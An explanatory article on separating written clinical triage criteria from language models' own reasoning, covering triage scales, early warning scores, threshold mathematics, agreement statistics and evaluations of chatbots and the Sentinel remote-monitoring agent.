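# Written triage standards in clinical AI agents: separating the criteria from the model's reasoning

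## What is a written triage standard, and what does it mean to separate it from a model?

Triage is the rapid sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it when patients arrive, and telephone services do it from a short conversation. Remote monitoring programmes, whose patients measure their own blood pressure, oxygen saturation or weight at home, do it for every reading that comes in. Clinicians call the outcome the disposition. It is a level of urgency, a place of care, or both, such as "call an ambulance", "see a doctor within 24 hours" or "home care". Emergency departments in the United States received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the triage scale that 94% of those departments use.

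A triage decision can be wrong in two ways. Under-triage gives a patient a less urgent level than the case warrants, so a seriously ill person waits or stays at home. Over-triage gives a more urgent level than the case warrants, which mostly harms other people, who queue behind someone who could have waited. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa et al., 2026), a paper on automating telephone triage, calls the stakes asymmetric for this reason. The asymmetry shrinks as volumes grow, though. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung et al., 2026) argues that over-triage may be just as dangerous in remote monitoring, because staff who receive too many alerts can no longer act on any of them. It cites Tele-HF, a trial of daily telephone monitoring in heart failure, in which the average patient set off 35 alerts over six months and no agreed procedure linked an alert to a response. The trial found no significant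 improvement in readmissions or deaths.

A written triage standard is a set of criteria, in words or numbers, that assigns patients to levels of urgency or places of care. People write it, revise it in numbered versions, and can read it before anyone applies it. Nurses have usually applied these standards, but a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, can now apply them too. Such a model can also triage without a standard, because training has stored a good deal of medical knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers of a triage system built on a language model can therefore leave the criteria in the weights, where nobody can read them, or separate them from the model by putting them in a document. The model then either only reads the case or reasons from the document.

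### Kinds of written standard

Emergency departments mostly use five-level scales. One is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. A nurse works through its four decision points in order. At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. If so, the patient is level 1. At point B, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is confused or in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient is level 2. At point C, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource each remaining patient will need. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need more than one are level 3. At point D, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if any of them is out of range, which for an adult means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation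 below 92%.

The counting rules at point C are exact. Three different blood tests count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Stitches count as one resource, and a tetanus injection counts as none. An adult with a cut that needs stitches and a tetanus injection is therefore level 4. If the nurse also expects an X-ray to look for glass, the same adult is level 3. If the adult also has a pulse of 115, the nurse would consider whether level 2 fits better.

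Other parts of the scale are much less exact. There is no definitive list of high-risk situations, and the handbook is written for nurses with emergency and triage experience. In research cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses were about 43% accurate at point B and 59% accurate with the scale as a whole. The version of the scale also matters. The 2023 edition dropped two questions from point B because nurses in crowded departments had been assigning levels by the number of free beds instead of the patient's condition. The Manchester, Australasian and Canadian scales give each level a time within which a physician should see the patient, but the American scale, the Emergency Severity Index, does not.

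Telephone triage services use protocols made of ordered questions. The nurse picks the guideline for the caller's complaint and asks its questions in order, from those that would justify an ambulance to those that fit care at home, until the caller answers yes. One question in the commercial set that Janiszewski and colleagues use asks whether the caller is vomiting and the vomit contains red blood or black material like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks on a single occasion. This question joins two conditions with "and" and adds an exception that cancels a yes. Because the questions are ordered, the nurse does not need to weigh findings against each other. A caller who would answer yes to an emergency-department question and to three milder ones goes to the emergency department, and the record shows which question decided it.

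Early warning scores work by adding up points. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which the National Health Service in England has adopted for adults, staff give points for each of six measurements according to how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) lists the point values on one page. Suppose a patient takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), has an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), and is alert (0). None of these values is alarming alone, but the total is 6, and a total of 5 or 6 requires urgent review by a clinician competent in acute illness. If the same patient needed oxygen to maintain that saturation, the total would be 8. A total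 of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

The College says the score should support clinical judgment, not replace it, and that a clinician's concern overrides a low total. It also says staff should not use the score for children under 16 or pregnant patients. When a hospital's software calculates the score, the College asks that the scoring and alert thresholds stay exactly as published.

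The loosest kind of standard is a short set of severity definitions with response times. Sentinel, which Kim and colleagues built to triage home readings, has four levels: "emergency" (staff contact the patient within an hour), "urgent" (they contact the patient within a day), "monitor" (the reading is reviewed within two weeks) and "not an issue" (no action is needed). The definitions come with examples and tie-breaker rules, such as choosing "emergency" when an immediate risk is uncertain but possible. They also come with guardrails against escalating a case merely because, for instance, the patient has had no recent contact with the clinic. All of this would fit on about a page, and it leaves nearly all the clinical judgment to the reader.

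These kinds of standard differ in how much of the decision the text fixes. Anyone who applies NEWS2 correctly to the same measurements gets the same total, and anyone who follows a telephone protocol with the same yes and no answers reaches the same disposition. The Emergency Severity Index fixes the order of the questions and the counting rules but relies on experience to decide who is "high-risk". With severity definitions, two careful readers can disagree. A program can take over only the part of the decision that the text fixes.

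### Degrees of separation

A prompt is the text that a model receives, such as instructions, the patient's record and perhaps a guideline. A tool call is a request, such as "fetch this patient's medications", that the model writes in a set format. Ordinary software then carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. A clinical AI agent is a language model that can make tool calls and take several steps before it gives a result. Ardic (2026), in a short review of the field, defines such agents by goal-directed planning, interaction with tools and adaptation to intermediate results, and notes that few studies have yet evaluated them prospectively in routine care. Sentinel is an agent in this sense, and it made about ten tool calls per reading.

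A rule executor, by contrast, contains no language model. It is a program that applies the rules of a standard and returns the same result whenever it gets the same inputs. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, who work on treatment guidelines and not on triage, give the cleanest formal statement of the difference. Where the model carries out the guideline itself, the whole process is one step:

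y = M(x, G)

The model M takes the patient's record x and the guideline G, and returns an answer y. In their alternative there are three steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

s = M(x, P), then O = R(s), then y = M(x, s, G_O)

Here P is the list of conditions that the guideline depends on. The model reads the record and assigns each condition a value from a fixed set, which gives the patient state s. The rule executor R follows the branches of the guideline from s to O, the set of decisions that the guideline allows. The model then writes its answer from G_O, the part of the guideline that belongs to O. If a condition needs a calculation, such as the stage of a cancer, the model extracts only the raw evidence and the executor does the calculation. Only R is guaranteed to give identical results. If the model reads the record differently on two occasions, s changes and the decision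 may change too.

With these terms the degrees of separation between a standard and a model can be put in order, from none to nearly complete.

At the lowest level of separation, the criteria exist only in the model's weights. The prompt contains the case and a request for a level of urgency. It may also contain other text that can be mistaken for criteria. Janiszewski and colleagues tested a baseline of this type whose prompt listed every permitted disposition, defined its urgency and added a clinical glossary, but gave no rule for matching a patient's symptoms to one disposition rather than another.

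One step up, the prompt names a standard that exists outside the model, as in "assign an Emergency Severity Index level", but doesn't include its text, so the text plays no direct part in the decision. The name may steer the model towards what it learned about that scale in training, but the prompt doesn't show which edition that was, or whether the model has mixed the official wording with textbooks and forum posts. A hospital that adopted the 2023 edition, which deleted two questions, could only hope that training had covered the change.

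In practice, a standard is separate from the model when the model receives it as text. The designer may paste the text into the prompt, as Kim and colleagues did with their severity guidelines, or the system may retrieve it for each case. Large collections require retrieval. The telephone set that Janiszewski and colleagues use has 314 adult guidelines, too many for one prompt, so a search step narrows them down and the model then picks the one that fits the complaint. An editor can change the criteria by editing a document, without retraining the model. However, the model still decides the triage level, and its training influences that decision along with the text, so this design doesn't guarantee that the decision will follow the document. Adherence is the degree to which a system's decisions follow the standard it was given, whether or not the standard is right, and it has to be tested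 empirically.

In the most separated design, the model answers the standard's questions or extracts the facts it depends on, and code then applies the standard to derive the disposition. This guarantees that the disposition follows from the answers, but not that the answers are true of the patient. If the model overlooks the black vomit in a caller's note, the code will follow the wrong branch of the rules. The design limits the model's errors to its answers to specific questions, which a person can check one at a time.

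From here on, "standard" means the written clinical criteria unless data formats are named explicitly. Kim and colleagues use the word differently when they credit Sentinel's ability to scale to its "standards-based architecture". They mean technical formats for exchanging health records, chiefly FHIR, which let the system fetch data from many hospitals without a custom connection to each. Sentinel also has a written triage standard, but a system could have either kind without the other. For example, it could fetch records through FHIR and pass them to a model that triages using only what it learned in training, or it could apply a written protocol to notes that someone pastes in by hand.

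### Executable guidelines before language models

Long before language models existed, people wanted to keep medical criteria in a readable document that a computer could also run. Experts from universities, government and industry drew up the Arden Syntax in 1989, and it became a formal standard in 1992. Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues (2018) recount in *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* that the syntax's designers wanted clinicians with little knowledge of computing to write the rules themselves, in something close to English. Each rule was a Medical Logic Module, with separate sections for its author, version and date, its rationale and literature, and its executable logic. PROforma, a later language, could describe whole processes built from actions, enquiries, decisions and plans. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*,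 used it for a task close to triage. Community pharmacists entered a patient's blood pressure, and the system advised urgent referral, a change of medication, or another check in two, four or eight weeks.

All such languages needed structured data. A rule about glucose can run only if the computer holds a glucose value in a known place and a known unit, and it cannot use a nurse's sentence about the patient. Hospitals stored even their structured data differently, so the Arden Syntax left each hospital to connect the rules to its own database. In an example from *Mapping the Entire Record* (Kraus, Toddenroth and colleagues, 2020), a rule begins with `glucose := READ {Glucose};`, and each hospital has to link the term in curly braces to its own data. A rule written in one hospital therefore did not run in the next until somebody had redone the connections, which became known as the curly braces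 problem. The hope that clinicians would write the rules also faded. Jenders and colleagues report that programmers and knowledge engineers became the main authors instead, and that they asked for loops, objects and other features that made the language more powerful but harder for doctors to read. Sutton and colleagues found PROforma's notation awkward for discussions with clinicians, so they drew the guideline in a different kind of diagram and translated it afterwards.

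A language model helps more with the first of these difficulties than the second. It can extract the values a rule needs from a free-text note, whereas those values used to come from database connections or a person filling in a form. Someone must still write criteria precise enough to run and plain enough for a clinician to check.

### Measuring triage decisions

Studies score a triage system by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, the judgment treated as correct, such as a majority vote of clinicians. A reference standard is different from a triage standard, despite the similar names. The table shows an invented service with 100 callers and three dispositions.

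| Reference judgment | System: emergency | System: see a doctor | System: home care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| See a doctor | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Home care | 2 | 10 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 52 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches. It caught 8 of the 10 emergencies, so its sensitivity for emergencies is 80%. Specificity is the share of other cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged. It left 82 of the 90 non-emergency callers unflagged, so its specificity is 91%. Callers to the right of the diagonal were under-triaged (6 callers), and those to the left were over-triaged (18 callers).

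The system agrees with the reference in 76 of 100 cases, but even a poor system can score high on overall agreement when most callers belong in one category. A system that sent everybody home would be right 60 times. Weighted kappa corrects for this. It weights each disagreement by its size and compares the total with the total expected if the system assigned dispositions at random in the same proportions. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the distance between the levels, scaled so that the largest possible error counts as 1. With three levels, an error of one level counts as 1/4 and an error of two levels as 1. The table has 22 errors of one level and 2 of two levels, so the weighted disagreement is 22 × 1/4 + 2 × 1 = 7.5. The total expected by chance is 25.5, so kappa is 1 − 7.5/25.5, or about 0.71. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the system that sends everybody home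 gets 0.

Published kappa values cover much of that range. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), three expert clinicians and several models judged the same 50 simulated triage conversations as they unfolded. The clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, and the best model scored 0.295. Sentinel scored 0.778 on 467 home readings. Its sensitivity was 88.5% (92 of 104) and its specificity 85.7% (311 of 363) when "emergency" and "urgent" were counted together as positive. For emergencies alone, it caught 23 of 24. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which urgency levels the study counted as positive. Kappa also has a limitation: it squares the distance between ratings, so it ignores the direction of an error. It penalizes sending an emergency patient home exactly as much as sending an ambulance to someone who didn't need one,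 so careful studies report under-triage and over-triage separately.

The reference standard also determines what a high score is evidence of. Janiszewski and colleagues scored their system on cases that the guideline's publisher wrote, each to test one question in one guideline, so a high score is mainly evidence of adherence to the guideline. Kim and colleagues scored Sentinel against clinicians who had the same severity definitions as the agent and applied them using their own judgment. A high score there is evidence of agreement with those clinicians, but any two of them chose the same level only 59.7% of the time.

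## Why write the criteria down instead of learning a threshold from data?

Software can triage without a protocol of questions or a language model. It compares a number with a cut-off and raises an alert if the number is too high or too low. The number may be a raw measurement, the difference between a measurement and the patient's average, or a risk estimated from past patients. Many remote monitoring programmes still use simple thresholds, as Kim and colleagues note. Thresholds cost almost nothing to run, so using a written standard instead needs a justification.

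### From fixed cut-offs to learned scores

A fixed cut-off such as "alert if oxygen saturation is below 92%" needs one comparison, and anyone can check it, but it applies the same limit to every patient. Someone with severe lung disease whose saturation has been 90% for years sets off an alert every morning, and the nurse who clears those alerts soon stops reading them.

The obvious repair is to compare patients with their own past. The software takes the last 30 days of readings, computes their mean and standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a reading from the mean), and converts today's reading into a z-score:

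z = (today's reading − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose an alert fires when z is below −2. A patient's oxygen saturation has averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and today it is 85%. Then z = (85 − 86) / 1.5 = −0.67, so no alert fires, and none would unless the saturation fell below 83%. The alert misses the danger because it only detects change from the patient's baseline, and 85% is usual for this patient but still dangerously low. Even on NEWS2's separate oxygen scale for patients whose doctors have set a lower target of 88–92%, a reading of 85% scores 2 points.

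A slow decline can also escape a learned threshold. Suppose a patient's saturation falls by the same amount every day for more than a month. A faster decline puts the latest reading further below the mean, but it also widens the standard deviation in proportion. With one reading a day and a 30-day window, the z-score is therefore about −1.8 whether the saturation falls by 0.05 or 0.2 points a day, and an alert set at −2 never fires. Kim and colleagues tested a 30-day baseline on the same readings as Sentinel. The baseline caught only 18.3% of the readings that clinicians judged urgent or worse, while fixed thresholds caught 98.1% but raised many false alarms.

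A learned risk score combines many facts about a patient into one probability. Its developers choose an outcome to predict, such as admission to intensive care. They use past visits with recorded outcomes to fit a model that predicts the outcome from what staff knew when the patient arrived. For each new patient, the model produces a probability p, and the software escalates the case if p is above a cut-off. Fitting the model determines how age, pulse and complaint combine into p, but does not determine the cut-off.

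### Choosing the cut-off from the costs of the two errors

Let p be the probability that a patient needs urgent care. Let C_under be the cost of missing a patient who needs it, let C_over be the cost of escalating one who doesn't, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Escalating is a mistake only if the patient did not need urgent care, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_under. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

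p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for escalating is a risk of 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05. Among 100 patients at exactly that risk, escalating everyone produces 95 false alarms, while escalating no one misses 5 cases, which is as bad as 5 × 19 = 95 false alarms. Someone who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should escalate at 0.01, and someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait until 0.5.

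The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of patients with an estimated risk of 5% turn out to need urgent care. It also uses a fixed value for C_over, the harm from a false alarm, which is realistic only while staff have time to spare. If a team can phone 50 patients a day, the fifty-first alert displaces a call that may have mattered more. C_over therefore rises with the number of alerts, which raises the best cut-off.

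Data can show how often patients die after a missed infection, but not how many hours of other people's waiting would be justified to prevent one death. That is a value judgment, and a team makes it by setting a threshold, even if nobody discusses it. Engineers who set the cut-off at 0.2 to get a manageable number of alerts have treated a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

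A written standard states the same judgment in words. Sentinel's tie-breaker, which favours "emergency" when a risk is merely possible, amounts to a very low cut-off that a nurse or a patient's relative can read and object to. But words are less exact than numbers, so one reader may call a 1% risk "possible" while another may want 10%. A hospital could make the judgment both exact and open to objection with a written criterion saying that it escalates at a 5% risk because it considers a missed case as bad as 19 false alarms.

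### The case for learned scores

Learned scores can use patterns that nobody has written down. A committee can agree on "pulse above 100", but would struggle to specify how much a pulse of 98 matters in an 81-year-old who arrived by ambulance with heart failure and a vague complaint. A fitted model can weigh all of these factors together without a committee agreeing on the wording. Its developers can also test the score against what later happened to patients, whereas studies of written standards often test only whether other clinicians would have chosen the same level.

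The existing standards are not very strong alternatives, either. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) criticises the Emergency Severity Index for relying heavily on the nurse's intuition, which invites bias and unwanted variation. The resource counts used to assign levels 3 to 5 also take little account of the risk of a bad outcome. The Emergency Nurses Association cites an accuracy of only 59% for nurses using the index.

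Taylor and colleagues also studied a learned triage tool in daily use at three emergency departments of one American health system, comparing the 180 days before its introduction at each site with the 180 days after. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic analysis of the same visits, describes the tool and gives the main results. Models fitted for each site use age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, the chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For the remaining patients, the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and the factors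 that contributed to it within seconds, and can choose another level.

The sites introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, and the comparison covers 174,648 visits. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5, who can often go through a fast track, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, so the share at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the investigators attributed 15.6 minutes of this drop to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff.

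Neither the retrospective evaluation by Kim and colleagues nor the synthetic cases of Janiszewski and colleagues offer comparable evidence from live care. But the study had no comparison group of departments without the tool over the same period, which included much of the pandemic, when the mix of patients was changing. The economic analysis has coauthors who work for the tool's vendor. Shorter stays also don't establish that triage became more accurate, because moving patients to levels 4 and 5 is a benefit only if they were safe to move. And since nurses still made the decisions, the results don't show how the score would perform on its own.

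*AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a study at the Mount Sinai Health System that compared triage nurses with a model trained on 1.8 million past visits. For 46,912 new visits to six emergency departments in September and October 2024, the nurses and the model each predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient. The model was right in 85.4% of cases and caught 70.8% of admissions, compared with 81.6% and 64.8% for the nurses. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's brought no improvement.

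However, urgent patients don't always need admission, so learned scores are most vulnerable to error in the choice of outcome. A patient with a severe allergic reaction who gets adrenaline at once may go home a few hours later without needing intensive care, surgery or a hospital bed. In the training data for a tool like the one Taylor and colleagues studied, that visit counts as low risk on all three outcomes because the treatment worked. The Emergency Severity Index identifies the same patient as urgent at its first question, about lifesaving interventions. Developers can add an outcome to cover such cases, but they have to notice the gap first, and then somebody has to write down which outcomes count.

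### The case for written criteria

A triage service often cannot choose its own criteria. Janiszewski and colleagues point out that the medical knowledge in a language model may not match the standards a service must follow. A score fitted to past patients may not match them either.

*Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement that gives the guideline basis for the correct answers in a 2026 test of a chatbot, includes a case in which a risk score and a written guideline lead to very different decisions. A 45-year-old has had two episodes of numbness in the left arm within a week, each lasting about 15 minutes, and now feels well. These may be transient ischaemic attacks, brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. The patient scores about 1 out of 7 on ABCD2, which estimates the risk of a later stroke, so a service that triaged by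 the score would let the patient wait. But the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidelines for England's health service, tells doctors not to use such scores to decide how urgent a referral is. They must refer everyone with a suspected attack immediately, for specialist assessment within 24 hours.

American guidance in the same supplement puts the risk of a stroke in the first 24 hours after an attack at about 4%. If that is the outcome that matters, the threshold formula recommends escalation only when a missed case is judged more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A system tuned to a ratio of 19 would therefore not escalate the average patient of this kind. NICE's rule also implies a ratio but doesn't state it. The rule does state who must be seen and how soon, so a doctor who disagrees knows what to dispute.

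The same patient also shows why local policy matters. The supplement accepts either the emergency department or a doctor's assessment within 24–48 hours as correct, because the better choice depends on whether a specialist clinic can guarantee a prompt appointment. A town with a daily clinic can include it in the written standard, and an editor can delete that line the day the clinic closes. A score fitted to visits from when the clinic was open would still assume it was available until the developers collected new data and refitted the model. Written rules also help in an outbreak, when staff need a criterion before there are enough cases to learn from.

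Editing written criteria quickly is risky because a changed question affects every later caller at once, possibly before anyone has tested it. A learned score's cut-off is also easy to change, for example from 0.05 to 0.03. But it is much harder to change how the score treats one group of patients, such as those with repeated numbness, without refitting the model or adding a written exception.

A written standard can also have a named owner. LaGrange Medical Software owns the telephone guidelines that Janiszewski and colleagues use, so a nurse who thinks a question is dangerous knows whom to tell, and an editor at the company can explain or change it. A learned tool also has a vendor responsible for it, but nobody at the vendor decided how much a pulse of 98 should count. Ownership also restricts who can read the standard. Janiszewski's team worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could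 not publish the guidelines, so only licensed users can read them.

Many written standards contain cut-offs, so the contrast between words and numbers is not as sharp as it may seem. NICE's cancer guideline requires an urgent referral for people aged 45 or over with unexplained visible blood in the urine. The danger doesn't jump at 45, and a learned score would have the advantage of treating a patient of 44 almost the same as one of 45. The American chest pain guideline uses a statistical estimate. Before any test, doctors look up the probability that a patient has coronary disease, and anything above 15% counts as intermediate to high risk. For a 62-year-old man with chest pressure on exertion, the probability is about 44%. The guideline specifies which score to use, the cut-off and what should follow.

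Combining a learned score with a written document looks better than using either alone. The score captures patterns that no committee could write down, while the document records the cut-off, the reason for it and the patients to whom the score does not apply. Written criteria matter most when outcomes are rare or misleading, when the right answer depends on local services, or when an outside body has already decided the question. When a hospital has plentiful data on an outcome that everyone agrees on, using a document without a learned score loses accuracy and gains little.

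### What models do when nobody supplies a standard

A chatbot without a written standard still has a threshold, because its training has left it with some tendency to tell people to go to hospital or stay at home. Nobody chose that tendency, and researchers can infer it only from the chatbot's answers.

In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on 39 clinical scenarios (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). Three physicians used published guidelines to help classify each case on a scale from A (stay at home) through B (see a doctor within weeks) and C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now). Each scenario came with and without objective data such as laboratory results. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care,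 and a remark meant to anchor the answer, for a total of 1,248 prompts. The prompts listed the four options but gave no criteria for choosing between them.

In the main set of scenarios with a single correct level, the chatbot chose that level 66.2% of the time. Its advice was more urgent than needed in 64.8% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, and less urgent than needed in 51.6% of responses about patients who needed the emergency department. The emergency figure, which drew wide press coverage, rests on 64 responses about two diagnoses. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other 5. In a separate set of unmistakable emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), the chatbot made no errors in 128 responses.

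The asthma errors show the chatbot applying an unwritten criterion. In the version with objective data, the patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler, could blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best, and had raised carbon dioxide in the blood. The graders, relying on asthma guidelines, took this as a sign of impending respiratory failure. But in its explanations, the chatbot repeatedly gave weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Its crisis notice for suicidal users followed no clear criterion. In three of the scenarios, a suicidal patient had identified a method. In one of them, the notice appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory values and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them. In the other two, it never appeared. A written rule that ties the notice to an identified method would cover all three scenarios,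 regardless of laboratory values.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated part of the test on six general-purpose models, though not on ChatGPT Health. On the four case descriptions behind the 51.6%, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when they sent the same rewritten messages but required a single-letter answer. In every under-triaged prose response, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the researchers scored as C, and it often added instructions to go to the emergency department if a symptom or test result worsened. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma cases belonged at D.

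Part of the measured error is therefore disagreement about the standard. A model given no written standard can lose marks because it misjudged the patient or because its threshold differs from the graders', and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

The worst results come from a small, older model. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave gpt-4o-mini Japanese descriptions of symptoms and ten possible actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. In urgent cases, 99.7% to 100% of its answers were under-triaged, depending on the settings. For a sudden severe headache, and for swollen lips with throat discomfort, its most common answer was self-care. Reducing randomness raised agreement between repeated runs from 0.44 to 0.91 with one of the prompts, but the answers were no safer. But Harada's prompts told the model to behave as a layperson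 and avoid diagnosis, so the audit may partly have measured how well it imitated a hesitant layperson. The audit included only six urgent scenarios, and no clinicians adjudicated which answers were acceptable.

Newer models do much better, but not well enough to go without written criteria. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (July 2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots without giving them a guideline. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. On the 50 questions where the patient needed emergency care immediately, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Some of that difference probably reflects ability, but some may reflect different unwritten thresholds, in which case the advice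 a patient gets depends on which company's app they use.

Asking a chatbot how confident it is and escalating the doubtful cases seems an unreliable way to apply the cost-based cut-off. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave the chatbots definitions of four levels of urgency and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Because the ratings hardly varied, a cut-off based on them could not separate safe answers from dangerous ones.

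Instructions can shift the threshold without retraining. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone had to see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in their study, although they tested these instructions only once. A complete standard may do more. The model that Janiszewski and colleagues used scored 0.47 unaided and 0.95 when it worked through the telephone guidelines, though the cases were written to test those same guidelines.

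## How does a reasoning agent work from a standard given as text?

A model that receives its standard as text has to work out what is happening to the patient and decide what the written criteria mean for that patient. Sentinel does both to triage the readings that patients send from home. It was built by AnsibleHealth, an American company that cares for people with several chronic illnesses. In an evaluation published in March 2026, Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel on stored readings, so no patient's care depended on its answers.

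### From a reading to a level of urgency

Sentinel handles blood pressure, oxygen saturation, pulse and weight. For each reading, the model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) receives the measurement, the written severity guidelines and access to 21 tools, which it calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to other software. Each tool returns one kind of information, such as the patient's medications, earlier readings or the meaning of a diagnosis code.

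In the main test of 500 readings, the agent always fetched the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medications, past encounters and earlier vital signs. It decided case by case what else to fetch, opening clinical notes for 54% of readings and summaries from other healthcare providers for 29%. The median reading took 94.5 seconds and cost about $0.34. The agent made 14.2 tool calls on average before choosing "emergency" and 8.7 before choosing "not an issue". Kim and colleagues take this difference as a sign of proportionate care. It could also mean that very sick patients have longer records, or that a longer search finds more reasons for concern.

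One reading was a weight of 72.05 kg, which can't be interpreted without context. Most of the clinicians who rated it chose "not an issue". The patient was an 87-year-old woman who took a diuretic, had swollen limbs and became breathless when lying flat. She had recently been in hospital twice and had gone home only the day before. Her weight had previously stayed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg. On the same day, her oxygen saturation was 90%, below her usual 92–96%, and her systolic blood pressure was 135, up from 89–119 in recent readings. The agent made 12 tool calls in 85 seconds, concluded that she was retaining fluid and chose "urgent" (contact within a day).

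It also considered "emergency" (contact within an hour), but rejected this because she had been exercising with stable circulation and the change had developed over days rather than hours. Two physicians who later reviewed the case agreed that the clinicians' rating was too low, but one chose "urgent" and the other "emergency".

The agent put the weight gain at 11.6 to 13.1 pounds (5.3 to 5.9 kg), or 8–9% of her body weight, which is correct only if measured from the lowest weight in her usual range. Measured from the highest, the gain was 3.3 to 3.9 kg, or about 5–6%. Either gain is worrying over two days, and a simple program would probably have flagged it too, since one of the fixed rules Kim and colleagues used for comparison covers any gain above 2 kg in two days. Unlike a rule in a program, which has to specify what it compares, a short written standard leaves that choice to whoever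 applies it, and here the agent used the comparison that made the gain look largest.

### How much the written standard decides

The agent and the clinicians worked from the same guidelines, including the tie-breaker that favours "emergency" when an immediate safety risk is "uncertain but possible".

The agent relied on this rule for an 82-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease, whose blood pressure was 172/117 and whose pulse was 59. Most of the clinicians chose "monitor". The agent found that her diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers, was usually about 79. Her pulse had been 111 at the previous reading four days earlier, and nobody had reconciled her medication list. The agent judged the danger "not just possible but probable" and chose "emergency", two levels above the clinicians' choice. Both reviewing physicians agreed with the agent, mainly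 because of the blood pressure.

The same tie-breaker applied to the woman who had gained weight, but the agent rated her case only "urgent". A strict reader could argue that an immediate risk was possible in an 87-year-old with fluid retention and falling oxygen saturation. The rule applies only after a risk has been judged possible, and the model makes that judgment. In both cases the agent's reasons also included a lack of recent clinical contact, which is not sufficient on its own under the guardrails.

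Clinicians have the same freedom, and they used it very differently. Each of the six rated 250 readings, and the number they called emergencies ranged from 2 (0.8%) to 40 (16.0%), although they all had the same definitions. The clinicians did not all rate the same readings, but chance differences between the sets are unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. This is a problem for any claim that a model "follows" such a standard, because two people who follow it conscientiously may give very different ratings.

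### Does the agent give the same answer twice?

Kim and colleagues ran the agent five times on each of 100 readings, and all five runs gave the same level for 83 of them. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several ratings and corrects for chance, was 0.850. Given how often the agent used each level, any two runs therefore agreed on about nine readings in ten. The model ran at its default temperature, which allows some randomness in its output, so a few differences are expected.

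Agreement was weakest for "urgent", with a kappa of 0.621. For "emergency" it was 0.798, but only 18 of the 500 answers were emergencies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.370 to 1.000. The high overall figure therefore mostly reflects readings that needed no prompt action.

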